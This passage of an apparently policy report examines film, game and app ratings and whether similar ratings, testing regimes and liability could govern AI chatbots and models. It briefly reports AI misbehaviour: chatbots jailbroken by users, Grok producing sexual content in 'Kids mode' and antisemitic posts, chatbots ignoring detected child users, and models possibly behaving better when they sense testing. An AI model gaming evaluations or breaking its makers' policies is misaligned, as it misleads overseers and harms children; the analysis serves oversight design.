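This method measures how often people shoot, but not how graphic the result is. A superhero film with bloodless gunfights in ten segments would score higher than a thriller with one horrifying murder. CARA does consider the difference, since its rules generally keep violence out of PG-13 films only if it is realistic and either extreme or persistent. The study therefore shows that PG-13 films contain much more shooting than they used to, but not that they are harder to watch than R-rated films.

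Patrick Markey, a psychologist at Villanova University, raised another objection in Newsday's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies tripled since 1985, study finds*, saying there was no evidence linking guns in films to real violence. He may be right, but the ratings could have become more lenient even if that did no harm.

CARA's better defence is that its standard is meant to change over time. Under its rules, ratings should reflect the current values of most American parents, and the appeals board should disregard comparisons with an older film if those values have probably changed since. So a PG-13 from 1990 need not mean the same thing as one from 2020, and the fair test is whether parents have relaxed as much as the ratings have.

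CARA's own survey of parents suggests that its raters are more lenient than the parents they are meant to represent. In the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents’ Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), 63% of parents said gun violence was inappropriate in a PG-13 film. That figure is probably somewhat too high for actual films, because parents answering an online question about "gun violence" may picture something worse than a typical action scene. Only 43% accepted a PG-13 for a film containing the "F-word", though the rules allow one use. Of the 220 parents who had recently seen a film they thought wrongly rated, 72% called a rating too soft and 12% too harsh.

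### What parents say, and who paid for the surveys

Parents are nevertheless happy with the system as a whole. The same survey, which the research firm PSB Insights conducted in November 2025, questioned 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16. It found that 91% agreed the ratings were helpful, 83% agreed they were accurate, and 85% said the films they had seen in the past year had the right rating. These figures have barely changed in a decade. Graves (2015), in *Survey Shows 93% of Parents Find Film Ratings Helpful*, reported that 80% of parents considered the ratings accurate.

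CARA commissioned both surveys, and its chairman wrote the 2015 announcement. The other rating bodies also publish their own research. ESRB's *No news is good news when it comes to appropriate video games* (2025) found that 77% of parents whose children play games check the rating every time or most of the time. The BBFC found that 96% of parents considered its ratings on Netflix helpful.

The problem with these survey results is mostly the headline questions. Few parents will disagree that a rating is helpful, because some information is better than none, and they can't easily judge its accuracy except by comparing it with their own taste. Asking parents what they would allow at each rating is more useful, because one can compare their answers with what the raters actually allow. There is no sign that anyone falsified the results, and the 2025 film survey published many awkward ones.

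### Missing labels on games

Some games sell loot boxes, which give players random rewards. Because loot boxes resemble gambling, the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, announced a warning label for them in April 2020. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) checked whether games carried it.

Xiao first compared the two bodies' decisions on 66 games that both had rated and at least one had labelled. The bodies disagreed on 40, mostly because PEGI went back and labelled older games while the ESRB did not. After he removed these and a few other excusable cases, five mistakes remained, four by the ESRB and one by PEGI. He concluded that buyers could generally rely on the labels on new games.

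His second test covered popular mobile games in the Google Play Store, where developers fill in the IARC questionnaire themselves. Of the games with loot boxes, 71% had no label. Many of these were allowed to go without one, because the IARC required the label only for games submitted after February 2022. The most popular games are often older, so the rule exempted many of the games parents were most likely to come across.

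Britain then tried a stricter version. In 2022 the government decided to let the industry regulate loot boxes before considering a law, and the trade body Ukie published eleven principles a year later. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain before and after the principles took effect in July 2024, playing each game for an hour. In the second round, 81 games had loot boxes. Of these, 19 disclosed this on their store page, seven gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found, and none asked for a parent's consent before selling one to a player under 18.

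Xiao and Lund also sent Ukie and Apple evidence against the games that had failed the first round. Months later, all of those games were still breaking the rules, and Apple had not removed any of them. Ukie had no power to enforce its principles.

Ukie objected that the parental consent test ignored Apple's own parental controls. Xiao and Lund replied that those controls usually prompt a parent to approve a purchase of in-game currency without disclosing that the child may spend it on loot boxes. Both sides have a point, but the dispute doesn't affect the other two results. Xiao favours stricter laws, which is a reason for some caution, though the researchers registered their methods and the pass mark before collecting the data.

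A law can work better than industry rules. Xiao cites earlier research in which 95.6% of high-earning games in mainland China, where disclosure is compulsory, published their loot box odds, compared with 64% in Britain under Apple's rules. But Belgium has treated loot boxes as illegal gambling since 2018, and 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them in mid-2022. Its gambling regulator lacked the resources to supervise thousands of foreign games companies.

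### Bias, independents and secrecy

The oldest complaint about film ratings is that they treat sex more harshly than violence. In 1990 the distributor Miramax sued the MPA over the X rating for *Atame!*, which CARA had based on two sex scenes and some of the language. The judge ruled against Miramax but agreed with much of the criticism, writing that the system condoned violence more readily than sex and that raters whose only qualification was being parents could not really protect children.

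The MPA can reply that the raters share parents' priorities. In its 2025 survey, an average of 59% of parents were very or extremely concerned about the various kinds of sexual content, compared with 45% for violence. This is a good answer if the ratings are meant to tell parents what they want to know, but not if they are meant to protect children from harm, because parents may worry about the wrong things. Valenti deliberately chose the first purpose. He said "I don't want social scientists" because he wanted people who could imagine themselves as a parent. Piepenburg would prefer ratings based on research into how films affect children.

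Independent filmmakers complain that the large studios get better treatment. Miramax, for example, argued that CARA had given milder ratings to studio films with similar content. But under the MPA's rules, its members take no part in individual rating decisions, and small companies pay lower fees. An independent can also refuse a rating, which a member studio cannot. The appeals board is harder to defend, because a filmmaker who objects to the system has to appeal to people who have accepted it. Independent companies can have seats, but the heads of the MPA and the cinema owners' association choose which companies get them, and a company must promise to submit all its films for rating and release them only with the ratings they receive.

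CARA also keeps the ballots and most raters' names secret. It says secrecy protects raters from pressure, which is reasonable when one vote can affect a film's income by millions of dollars. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the raters treat similar films alike. The MPA has become more open about its criteria. In late 2025 it published a guide that explains each commonly used description, including the difference between "bloody" and "strong bloody" violence. Deseret News reported that a ratings consultant who had spent more than 30 years on the board called it the most information the MPA had ever given out. The guide makes it easier to argue that a particular rating was wrong.

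### What made the ratings hold

Support from a few powerful sellers mattered more than the wording of the rules. In 1927 Hollywood's trade body issued a list of subjects to avoid but could not enforce it, and two years later producers were submitting only 21% of their scripts for review. The Hays Code included most of that list, but now the five largest studios, which owned 70% of the main cinemas in big cities, agreed to show only approved films. By 1948 the Code's office was overseeing about 95% of the films made in the United States. Cinemas and large games retailers later supported age ratings in the same way, whereas Apple let games with unlabelled loot boxes stay in its store.

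The rating body also has to control who uses its label. The MPA did not register its original X rating as a trademark, so anyone could use it, and pornographers did. Serious filmmakers then avoided the X, and in 1990 the MPA replaced it with a trademarked NC-17.

Governments helped by threatening to step in. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave American television companies a choice between writing their own ratings and having a federal committee do it. That December, the companies announced six age categories (Cederqvist, 1997, *Audio-visual Industry Announces Ratings Scheme*). Critics suspected that the companies had kept the categories vague to protect their advertising income, and wanted letters for violence, sex and language. The industry said this would be unmanageable, but within a year it agreed to add them, while federal regulators were still deciding whether to accept the scheme.

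Television also shows the limits of such a threat. Film raters handled perhaps ten or fifteen films a week, but television had about 10,000 hours of programmes. It also had no cashier to turn children away. Parents had to block programmes themselves with the "V-chip", a device that the same law required in new sets, and few did. Mobile games have both problems on a larger scale and, unlike films, they also change after release.

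Finally, complying did not cost the industry much. Between 2000 and 2011, films open to unaccompanied children earned an average of $67 million at the American box office, compared with $34 million for those rated R or NC-17. Some of that gap reflects the kinds of film involved, but it gives studios a strong reason to seek a milder rating. They can usually get one by making a few cuts, and if they refuse to make them, they can still release the film to adults.

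## Applying ratings to AI systems and their output

People who want ratings for AI disagree about what to rate. Some want a label showing parents whether a chatbot is suitable for a child. Others want to know how much of a song or film came from AI. A rating body could also grade a model's dangerous capabilities, such as its ability to break into computer networks. Film boards already judge what is suitable for children, so their methods should work best for rating children's use of chatbots, though they have problems even there.

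### A voluntary rating for AI products

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, proposed copying the film rating system in *A Voluntary AI Rating System Can Balance Innovation and Consumer Protection*, published in the University of Chicago Stigler Center's ProMarket, probably in late 2025. Two teenagers had died by suicide after prolonged use of AI companions, and states were responding with different rules for chatbots. Frazier worried that these rules would conflict. If two states each required children's companions to be "factually accurate", they might still disagree about the right answer to a question on faith or sexual identity. A large company could maintain two versions of its product, but a startup with a budget of $55,000 a month might not be able to.

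Under the proposal, a developer could submit its model to an independent assessor, who would test it against published criteria. A model that passed would get a label such as "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate", "financial-advisory" or "expert-verified for legal or medical contexts". Frazier expects developers to take part because the label would attract customers and reduce their legal risk.

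Some of these labels would mean much more than a film rating does. "Child-safe" resembles a PG rating, but "expert-verified" implies that the answers are correct, and film boards don't judge accuracy. The assessor would need doctors and lawyers to check the answers. A mistaken medical label might also be worse than no label, because people would rely on it.

Frazier leaves open who should run the system. One option is a body of independent experts like the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment. The other is an industry coalition like the council that sets security standards for payment cards. A council of developers, state regulators, consumer advocates, academics and civil-society groups would govern either body, with council members serving staggered terms. Frazier also admires the Forest Stewardship Council, which divides votes equally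 among industry, environmental and community chambers and requires all three to agree. This arrangement would stop large developers from taking over, but any chamber could block the updates to the criteria that Frazier wants as the technology changes.

Under Frazier's proposal, state attorneys general would enforce the ratings through existing consumer-protection law. They could sue a company that falsified its rating, and would monitor whether the rating body applied its own standards. Texas has already reached a settlement with an AI company, Pieces Technology, after investigating whether its product was as accurate as it claimed. This enforcement would miss developers that never apply for a rating, because they would have no rating to misrepresent. Cinemas solved this problem for films by refusing to show unrated ones. App stores could similarly refuse to list unrated chatbots, but Frazier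 doesn't give them that role.

The nonprofit Fathom is promoting a similar idea, a voluntary safety certification modelled on the one Underwriters Laboratories created for light bulbs. Legislators in at least four states have introduced bills for such certifications, according to Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*.

### Meta's use of PG-13

In October 2025, Meta announced that the PG-13 film rating would guide what teenagers see on Instagram. Three days later, Mosseri and Wang (2025), the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, explained in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* how this would apply to chatbots. They wrote that Meta's AIs should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film for their age.

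Meta had not consulted the MPA, which owns the PG-13 trademark. The MPA sent a letter demanding that Meta "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from film ratings (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). The MPA argued that Meta could not claim to follow PG-13 because the parents who rate films watch them in full first, whereas Meta seemed to rely heavily on automated tools. The MPA's lawyer also feared that people dissatisfied with Meta's automated classification would start to doubt film ratings too, according to Finnegan, a law firm that represented the MPA.

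Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) settled in March 2026. According to the MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to use the term “PG-13” much less and to add a disclaimer that the MPA does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram. Meta did not change its underlying content policies.

The MPA was protecting a trademark, but its objection would apply to anyone who puts a film rating on a chatbot. Parents know roughly what PG-13 means because they have seen PG-13 films, but they have no similar experience of PG-13 conversations. In this case, the company was also judging its own product.

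The film standard also leaves out some of what worries parents about chatbots. A companion chatbot could tell a lonely thirteen-year-old every night that it had missed her, without saying anything unfit for a PG-13 film. Meta seems to have recognised that content limits were not enough. In the same announcement, it promised to let parents switch off their teenagers' chats with AI characters, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use its general AI assistant.

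### Age ratings in the app stores

App stores already put age ratings on chatbots, but developers largely rate their own apps. Apple calculates the rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire, according to its *Age ratings values and definitions*. Apple recently added questions and told developers to take "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" into account. 9to5Mac reported that developers who had not answered the new questions by 31 January 2026 could no longer update their apps.

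Deepsee.io, a company that checks the quality of advertising space, looked at 4,346 AI companion apps in the Apple and Google stores in July 2026. It found that 60% had age ratings that allowed minors, according to PPC Land's *Buyers lose age ratings on 60% of 4,346 AI companion apps*. More than a third of the Apple listings, including one called "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend", had a 4+ rating, which is meant for apps with no objectionable material.

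The same app can also have different ratings on Google Play and Apple's App Store. Of the 306 apps that Deepsee found in both, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple, while the reverse was true of only four. Character.AI, which has 50 million downloads on Google Play, was rated Teen there and 17+ by Apple. *QwenSafe* (2026) attributes such differences to the different questions in the stores' questionnaires, so they need not mean that developers lied. Even so, a parent with an iPhone and a child with an Android phone would see conflicting advice about the same app.

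On Apple's store, 132 apps got a milder rating, including 57 that fell from 17+ to 4+, and 120 got a stricter one. Some of these changes may reflect Apple's new questions. Deepsee sells screening tools to advertisers, so it has an interest in showing that store ratings are unreliable, though anyone can look up the ratings it cites.

*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of the popular apps. The study identified 489 companion apps and tried 30 of them, deliberately including the ten with the most reviews. Of the 30, 24 had an adult rating in at least one store. This fits Deepsee's figures, because the worst ratings were mostly on obscure apps. On Apple's store, apps rated 17+ made up 49% of Deepsee's listings but had 81% of the user reviews.

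A correct rating does little if the app doesn't enforce it. Five of the 24 adult-rated apps in the academic study never asked the user's age, and many of the others accepted whatever age the user gave. Deepsee found that Character.AI restricted an account whose owner claimed to be under 18, but a new account registered on the same device with an adult's date of birth got full access within minutes.

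*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes 1,050 automated experiments on general chatbots, using prompts that stated or hinted at the user's age. The chatbots could estimate age but took no action when they identified a child, contrary to their makers' policies.

### Independent ratings for children

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for advising parents on films and games, has the most developed independent AI ratings. In May 2026 it launched a Youth AI Safety Institute with a budget of $20 million a year. The institute publishes standards, tests the products that children use most, and tells parents the results, an approach that Common Sense Media (2026) compares to crash tests for cars. Developers don't have to submit their products to be rated, so they can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to take part.

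To test an AI product, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute first consults specialists in child development and mental health about what is acceptable. People then hold long, realistic conversations with the product, including some designed to make it misbehave, and the institute gradually automates the tests that work. Common Sense's ratings have included "moderate risk" for Claude, "high risk" for ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini for schools, and "unacceptable risk" for Grok (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*).

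Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the institute. It says funders have no influence on its tests or what it publishes, and its conflict-of-interest policy keeps funders' current employees off the advisory board. The ratings show no obvious favouritism. Claude got the mildest of the four ratings, but ChatGPT did no better than Gemini, whose maker, Google, is not a listed funder. However, Common Sense had assessed several of these products before it launched the institute, so its ratings of the funders' next models will be a better test of favouritism.

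These ratings also go out of date. In August 2024 Common Sense called Claude a "minimal risk", according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). By May 2026 it had raised that to "moderate". Claude had changed a great deal in between, and the standard may have too, so a parent could not tell from the two labels whether Claude had become less safe.

### Labels for music and films made with AI

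In July 2026 the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the Recording Industry Association of America and six other groups proposed labels for the use of AI in music recordings, modelled on the parental advisory sticker for explicit lyrics. A capital "AI" means that AI generated all or most of the creative elements, including the lead vocals or key instrumental parts. A lower-case "ai" means that humans substantially created the recording but used generative AI for some expressive elements, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here*.

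The labels are voluntary, and it was unclear in July whether any streaming service would adopt them. A trade group representing Apple Music, Amazon and Spotify welcomed better information about AI use but did not promise to display the labels. Some uploaders copy real bands' recordings and use bots to inflate play counts, and they have the least reason to label their tracks honestly.

Streaming services can check some tracks themselves. Deezer, a French service, reported in April that 44% of new uploads were AI-generated, or about 75,000 tracks a day. It has since launched a detector that it calls 99.8% accurate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). By Deezer's figures, about 95,000 daily uploads are not AI-generated. If the detector is wrong about 0.2% of those, it would wrongly flag around 190 tracks a day, so musicians would need a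 way to appeal. Deciding whether AI made the "primary portion" of a song is also harder than detecting a song generated entirely from a prompt.

*The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System* (2026), by the critic Kaufman, calls for a rating that shows how much of a production AI created. Kaufman quotes the video journalist Dave Jorgenson, who suggested a scale from one to ten. A film whose editor used AI only to transcribe dialogue for captions would score one, and a video generated from a single prompt would score ten. Kaufman wonders how anyone would tell a two from a three, and suggests that four levels, from "no AI" to "fully AI", might work better. Some filmmakers already include their own statements, such as the one in the credits of *Heretic* that nobody used generative AI to make the film.

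A film board could not assign an AI-use rating just by watching the film. A shot of a crowd filmed with 500 extras might look identical to one generated by a model, so the board would depend on the studio's records. Kaufman doubts that studios would cooperate, because audiences increasingly dislike AI-generated work. Age ratings gave the studios more freedom, but an AI-use rating would mostly expose them to criticism.

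The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act 2026* (2026), a bill from June, would make labels compulsory and penalize violations under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Commission could exempt trivial content. Even if perfectly enforced, a label disclosing AI use would not help parents judge whether a song is suitable for children, because both people and AI can make obscene songs as well as harmless ones.

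### A letter grade for danger

Letter grades for AI safety already exist, but they apply to companies rather than individual systems. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a report card on which the best mark was a C-plus. *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee, 2025) reports that Anthropic was one of two companies to receive it. Such grades can embarrass companies or inform legislators, but how customers should use them is less clear.

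Crash-test ratings influence buyers largely because buyers will ride in the cars they choose. An AI model might instead get an F for a danger that falls on everyone roughly equally, such as its ability to help someone make a pathogen. An accountant who used that model to write invoices would be no worse off than if they had chosen a model with an A, and would have a good reason to buy the F model if it were cheaper or better at spreadsheets.

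A public grade could help criminals who want to break into networks, because they could look for the model with the worst grade for cyber capability. A security company might want the same model for legitimate reasons. The risk of criminal use is one argument for keeping detailed results confidential, as the federal government does with its classified cyber benchmark.

A single letter grade would also hide differences between risks that need different precautions. A model that was excellent at finding software flaws but useless for biology might get the same C as one that was moderately dangerous at both. A grade for what a model can do also differs from a grade for what its developer lets users do with it, since a highly capable model behind good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify.

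Classifying models by danger is still useful when the result triggers action, as in developers' safety frameworks. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and argues that it should do the same with the most powerful models. A medicine regulator keeps a dangerous drug off the market or restricts who can get it, rather than giving it a poor rating and leaving patients to decide.

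### Why a model is harder to rate than a film

Every viewer of a film sees the version that the raters watched. A chatbot produces new text for each user. That text depends on the question, the earlier conversation, the product's instructions and some randomness, so two children can ask the same question and get different answers.

Users can also change a chatbot's output, which they can't do with a film, and they regularly get chatbots to break their rules. Problems may appear only after a long conversation. Brigham and colleagues cite a risk assessment in which Grok produced sexual and violent content after prolonged use, even in its "Kids mode". A rater who asked one question at a time would probably have missed this.

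Games are a closer comparison than films, because players, like users of an AI system, influence what happens. But a games publisher can show the raters its most extreme content because its own staff made it. An AI developer doesn't know its model's worst possible answer, so it could fill in a ratings questionnaire honestly but inaccurately.

Finally, AI models may gain new capabilities, and so new risks, every week or month, as KRDO reported. Film raters can watch a new cut in two hours. After a chatbot update, most earlier test results may still hold, but the rating body can't know which ones without testing again.

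### What 3,000 clean conversations would prove

A rating body could not read every possible conversation with a chatbot, so it would have to test a sample. If it held 3,000 test conversations and found no failures, such as a sexual message to a child, the chatbot could still fail in other conversations.

If an AI system fails once in 1,000 conversations on average, 3,000 test conversations have about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. The chance of seeing none is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would be even easier to catch, so after 3,000 conversations without a failure, the rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

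A popular chatbot might have 10 million conversations a day. At 1 in 1,000, it would fail 10,000 times a day and could still have passed the test. The limit falls only in proportion to the number of tests:

| Test conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
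| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. Whether the limit is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. For a chatbot used by teenagers, 10,000 swear words a day would be a minor problem, but 10,000 messages encouraging self-harm would be a disaster. A rating body would therefore need a separate pass mark for each kind of failure, and many more tests for the serious ones.

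The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Testers try to provoke failures, so ordinary users may see fewer of them. But testers may overlook whole types of conversation, such as those that last for months, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested. The calculation also assumes that every failure is noticed. If an automated grader misses half of them, 3,000 apparently clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 500, or 20,000 failures a day.

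The results are weaker still for any one group. If only 300 of the 3,000 test conversations imitate a child under 13, the limit for young children is 1 in 100, even though the rating may exist for their sake.

More testing is possible but takes a lot of labor. If each conversation takes a person 20 minutes to hold and assess, 3,000 of them take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Repeating that for monthly updates would keep about six people busy full-time on one product. Automated testers could run millions of conversations, but the ratings would then depend more heavily on automated graders.

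### Rating the safeguards and default settings

A rating body could avoid much of this problem by rating a product's safeguards and default settings, and rechecking them at each update. It would ask whether the product finds out a user's age, what it does when a user says they are twelve, whether romantic role-play is off by default, and whether a child can easily undo the restrictions. These features are far fewer than the possible conversations, and an assessor can inspect many of them directly.

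Brigham and colleagues' study shows that this is practical, since one researcher did all 30 walkthroughs in a month. Four of the apps offered parental controls, all among the ten most reviewed. Fourteen displayed a warning that the user was talking to an AI or reading AI-generated content, but only two kept it visible throughout the chat. Talkie Lab had a "Teenager Mode" that disabled image generation and stopped users from creating or sharing companions. A parent could compare apps on these points without knowing anything about failure rates.

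Some safeguards, such as a screen that asks for a date of birth, are either present or absent. A few minutes of testing showed that Character.AI's age check was easy to get around. Other safeguards work only some of the time. A filter that blocks sexual messages may miss one in 1,000, and finding that out takes as many test conversations as before. Rating safeguards therefore reduces the sampling problem but doesn't remove it. A cautious label would say that the product has a filter and give the filter's measured failure rate, instead of calling the product "child-safe".

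Re-rating would work best if each label applied to a particular version and expired when the developer changed the model, the filters or the default settings. The rating body could rerun its automated tests after every change and use human testers only for large ones. It would have to decide for itself which changes count as large, since a developer would rather keep its existing label.

The rating body could also let developers run the tests and then audit a sample of the results itself, much as the British film board does with Prime Video. This would be faster, and developers have records of real conversations that outsiders lack. But the audits would have to be frequent, because app store ratings have proved unreliable when developers fill in the answers and few people check them.

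Age ratings for AI products require a way to identify users who are children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, suggests a "child flag". Parents would set it once on a device, which would signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. The flag would serve the same purpose as a cinema cashier's age check without requiring every adult to show identification. Because it is optional, it would not help children whose parents never switch it on. Ambrose also advises against relying on warning labels and prefers parental controls and industry standards.

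The same approach could give customers some information about a model's dangerous capabilities, as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers. It would not work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the safeguards that earned it the rating.

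## What would make companies comply

A developer that has agreed to outside checks may still want to release its model when the checks go badly. Competitors, courts, business partners, insurers and governments could each penalize it for doing so, but some would act too late and others could not penalize a company that never joined the scheme.

### A public objection by a rival

财联社 reported that Musk is relying on the legal risk a developer would face if a rival publicly warned about its model. A warning might also reduce sales before anyone sued, since a hospital choosing between two similar models may well avoid the one a competitor has called dangerous.

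Something similar happened in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Safety experts at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for not publishing safety research (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”*). One of them admitted hesitating because they worked for a competitor. xAI had released Grok 4 by then, and kept selling it.

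An objection before release might have more effect, but only if rivals are willing to speak and customers believe them. A reviewer whose own model is due for testing next month has a reason to stay quiet. The testing agreement also has to allow objections, because under an ordinary confidentiality clause the developer could sue a reviewer for describing the test results.

### Liability after an ignored warning

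People harmed by a model can sue its developer. Axios' *Who pays when AI strays* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before deployment. Musk's plan could strengthen that incentive, because a written warning is useful evidence of negligence.

In a US negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. Many courts explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

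B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm.

Suppose that repairing a model's safeguards would cost its developer $20 million in delayed sales. If the developer reasonably believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will enable a $5 billion disaster, the expected loss is $5 million, and releasing it unchanged may be reasonable. If a reviewer then shows that a simple prompt gets around the safeguards, and this raises the estimated chance to 1 in 50, the expected loss becomes $100 million, and releasing the model unchanged looks negligent. Juries rarely do this calculation explicitly, but they weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it.

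After a written warning, the developer can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. It may also owe punitive damages. California, for example, allows them when there is clear and convincing evidence that a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety, and ignoring the warning would help prove that.

A rival's warning would be much more useful in court as a dated report containing the original prompts and answers than as a remark on one of Musk's regular safety calls. Under the hearsay rules, a plaintiff can normally use a rival's letter to show what the developer knew, but not to prove that the rival was right. To prove that, the plaintiff needs expert witnesses, who will want to see the prompts and answers.

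Plaintiffs would still face obstacles. The developer may argue that a criminal caused the harm, although this defence is weaker if the reviewer warned about that very crime. In most states, strangers also cannot recover purely financial losses under negligence law, and these could be most of the damage from a cyberattack. Lawsuits take years, and as Thomas pointed out, a catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay.

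It is unclear whether liability would encourage developers to join a review scheme. A company that no rival tests receives no written findings that could be used against it in court. But a developer can present a clean review as evidence of reasonable care, and if most of the industry accepts review, a plaintiff can hold a refusal against the company. Courts don't treat industry custom as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner lost barges in a storm after failing to fit radios that would have received weather warnings. The court held the owner liable even though few other owners supplied radios, so a developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless.

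### Fines and expulsion under a contract

An industry body can also fine or expel its members if they have signed a contract that allows it. Payment cards are the best-known example, and Frazier mentioned them in ProMarket as a possible model for AI ratings. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council to maintain a common security standard for anyone who handles card data, but the council doesn't enforce it.

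Card networks enforce the rules through a chain of contracts. A network requires the banks that process card payments to make their merchants comply, and the banks write that duty into their contracts with merchants. Large merchants have an assessor check them every year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. In the worst case, the merchant can no longer take cards, which few shops could survive.

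The system has had conspicuous failures. Assessors certified Heartland Payment Systems, a large card processor, in 2008, and in January 2009 the company disclosed one of the largest thefts of card data up to that time. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies only after the theft, and restored it within months. The certificate described the company's security on the day of the assessment. A review of an AI model has the same limit if the model changes afterward.

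Large fines can also be hard to collect. American courts enforce a clause that fixes damages in advance if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is simply a punishment. In 2013 the retailer Genesco sued Visa over about $13 million that Visa had charged Genesco's banks after hackers broke into Genesco's systems, arguing in part that the charges were a punishment. An AI standards body would find it difficult to estimate the loss from a skipped test. It could ask members to pay deposits so that it would not have to sue for the money, though a member could still sue to get its deposit back.

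Expulsion works only if members need something that the body controls. A broker whom FINRA expels has to leave the business, because the law makes membership compulsory. A developer that left the planned Standards Authority could go on selling its models. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill looked at similar arrangements in other industries. The American Chemistry Council can expel companies that break its safety code, but the commission cited an analysis suggesting that pressure from other executives at industry meetings had done more to make companies comply.

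### Refusal by cloud providers and app stores

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud platforms that many developers need, and they could refuse to offer a model there until its developer showed that outsiders had tested it. Apple and Google could do the same in their app stores, much as cinemas refused unrated films.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a feasibility study, suggests that this kind of control is promising. It lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting a model while people are using it, such as checking customers' identities, filtering answers and switching the model off. For evidence of what was already possible, Ansari searched the documentation of Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. Ansari then rated each mechanism in four scenarios as a main lever, a supporting measure, irrelevant or structurally impossible ("blocked").

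| Scenario | Main levers | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control by cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Regulation by one country | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement between countries | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Platforms did best because every request to a model they host passes through their systems. Google's Vertex AI, for instance, runs its own check for child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Anthropic's Claude, on top of whatever Anthropic does.

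Self-regulation did worst because an industry group can't compel outsiders, and its members mostly agree to do what they already do. The main tool available under self-regulation was letting others monitor a model's written reasoning, which labs can agree on more easily than legislators can specify. The three blocked mechanisms would use hardware or cryptography to prove which model is running or that it ran as claimed. They need an independent body to verify the proof.

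That last result covers only self-regulation without an independent certifier. Ansari wrote that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise the three ratings. The Standards Authority plans to accredit auditors, so it would fall outside Ansari's definition. Self-regulation with auditors would probably still come last, though, because even if all three blocked mechanisms became main levers, it would have four, one fewer than agreements between countries.

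The ranking is one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, but only for how ready the technology was, and nobody independently checked the scenario ratings. Counting levers gives an off-switch the same weight as a limit on the number of requests. The study covers models already in use, so it offers no direct evidence on whether companies would respect a testing window before release.

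Platforms would also have mixed motives. Google would have to police its own models, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A developer with its own data centres can sell access through its own website, which an app store can't remove. Nobody needs a cloud provider's permission to run an open-weight model on their own computers. An agreement among platforms to refuse a model might be an illegal boycott, so it would be safer for each to decide alone.

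### Penalties for false safety claims

A developer that falsely says its model passed a review risks action by the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general under laws against deceptive business practices. California's SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

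These laws give companies a reason to keep their voluntary promises. Once a company advertises that rivals test every model before release, skipping a test could make the advertisement deceptive. But strict enforcement could lead companies to replace specific promises with statements too vague to disprove, such as "we take safety seriously."

Officials would also have to check whether technical claims were true. Frazier argued in ProMarket that attorneys general would need data scientists, AI auditors and engineers for this, funded by state legislatures or federal grants. The penalties may be too small as well, since $1 million is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing power.

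### How the nuclear industry polices itself

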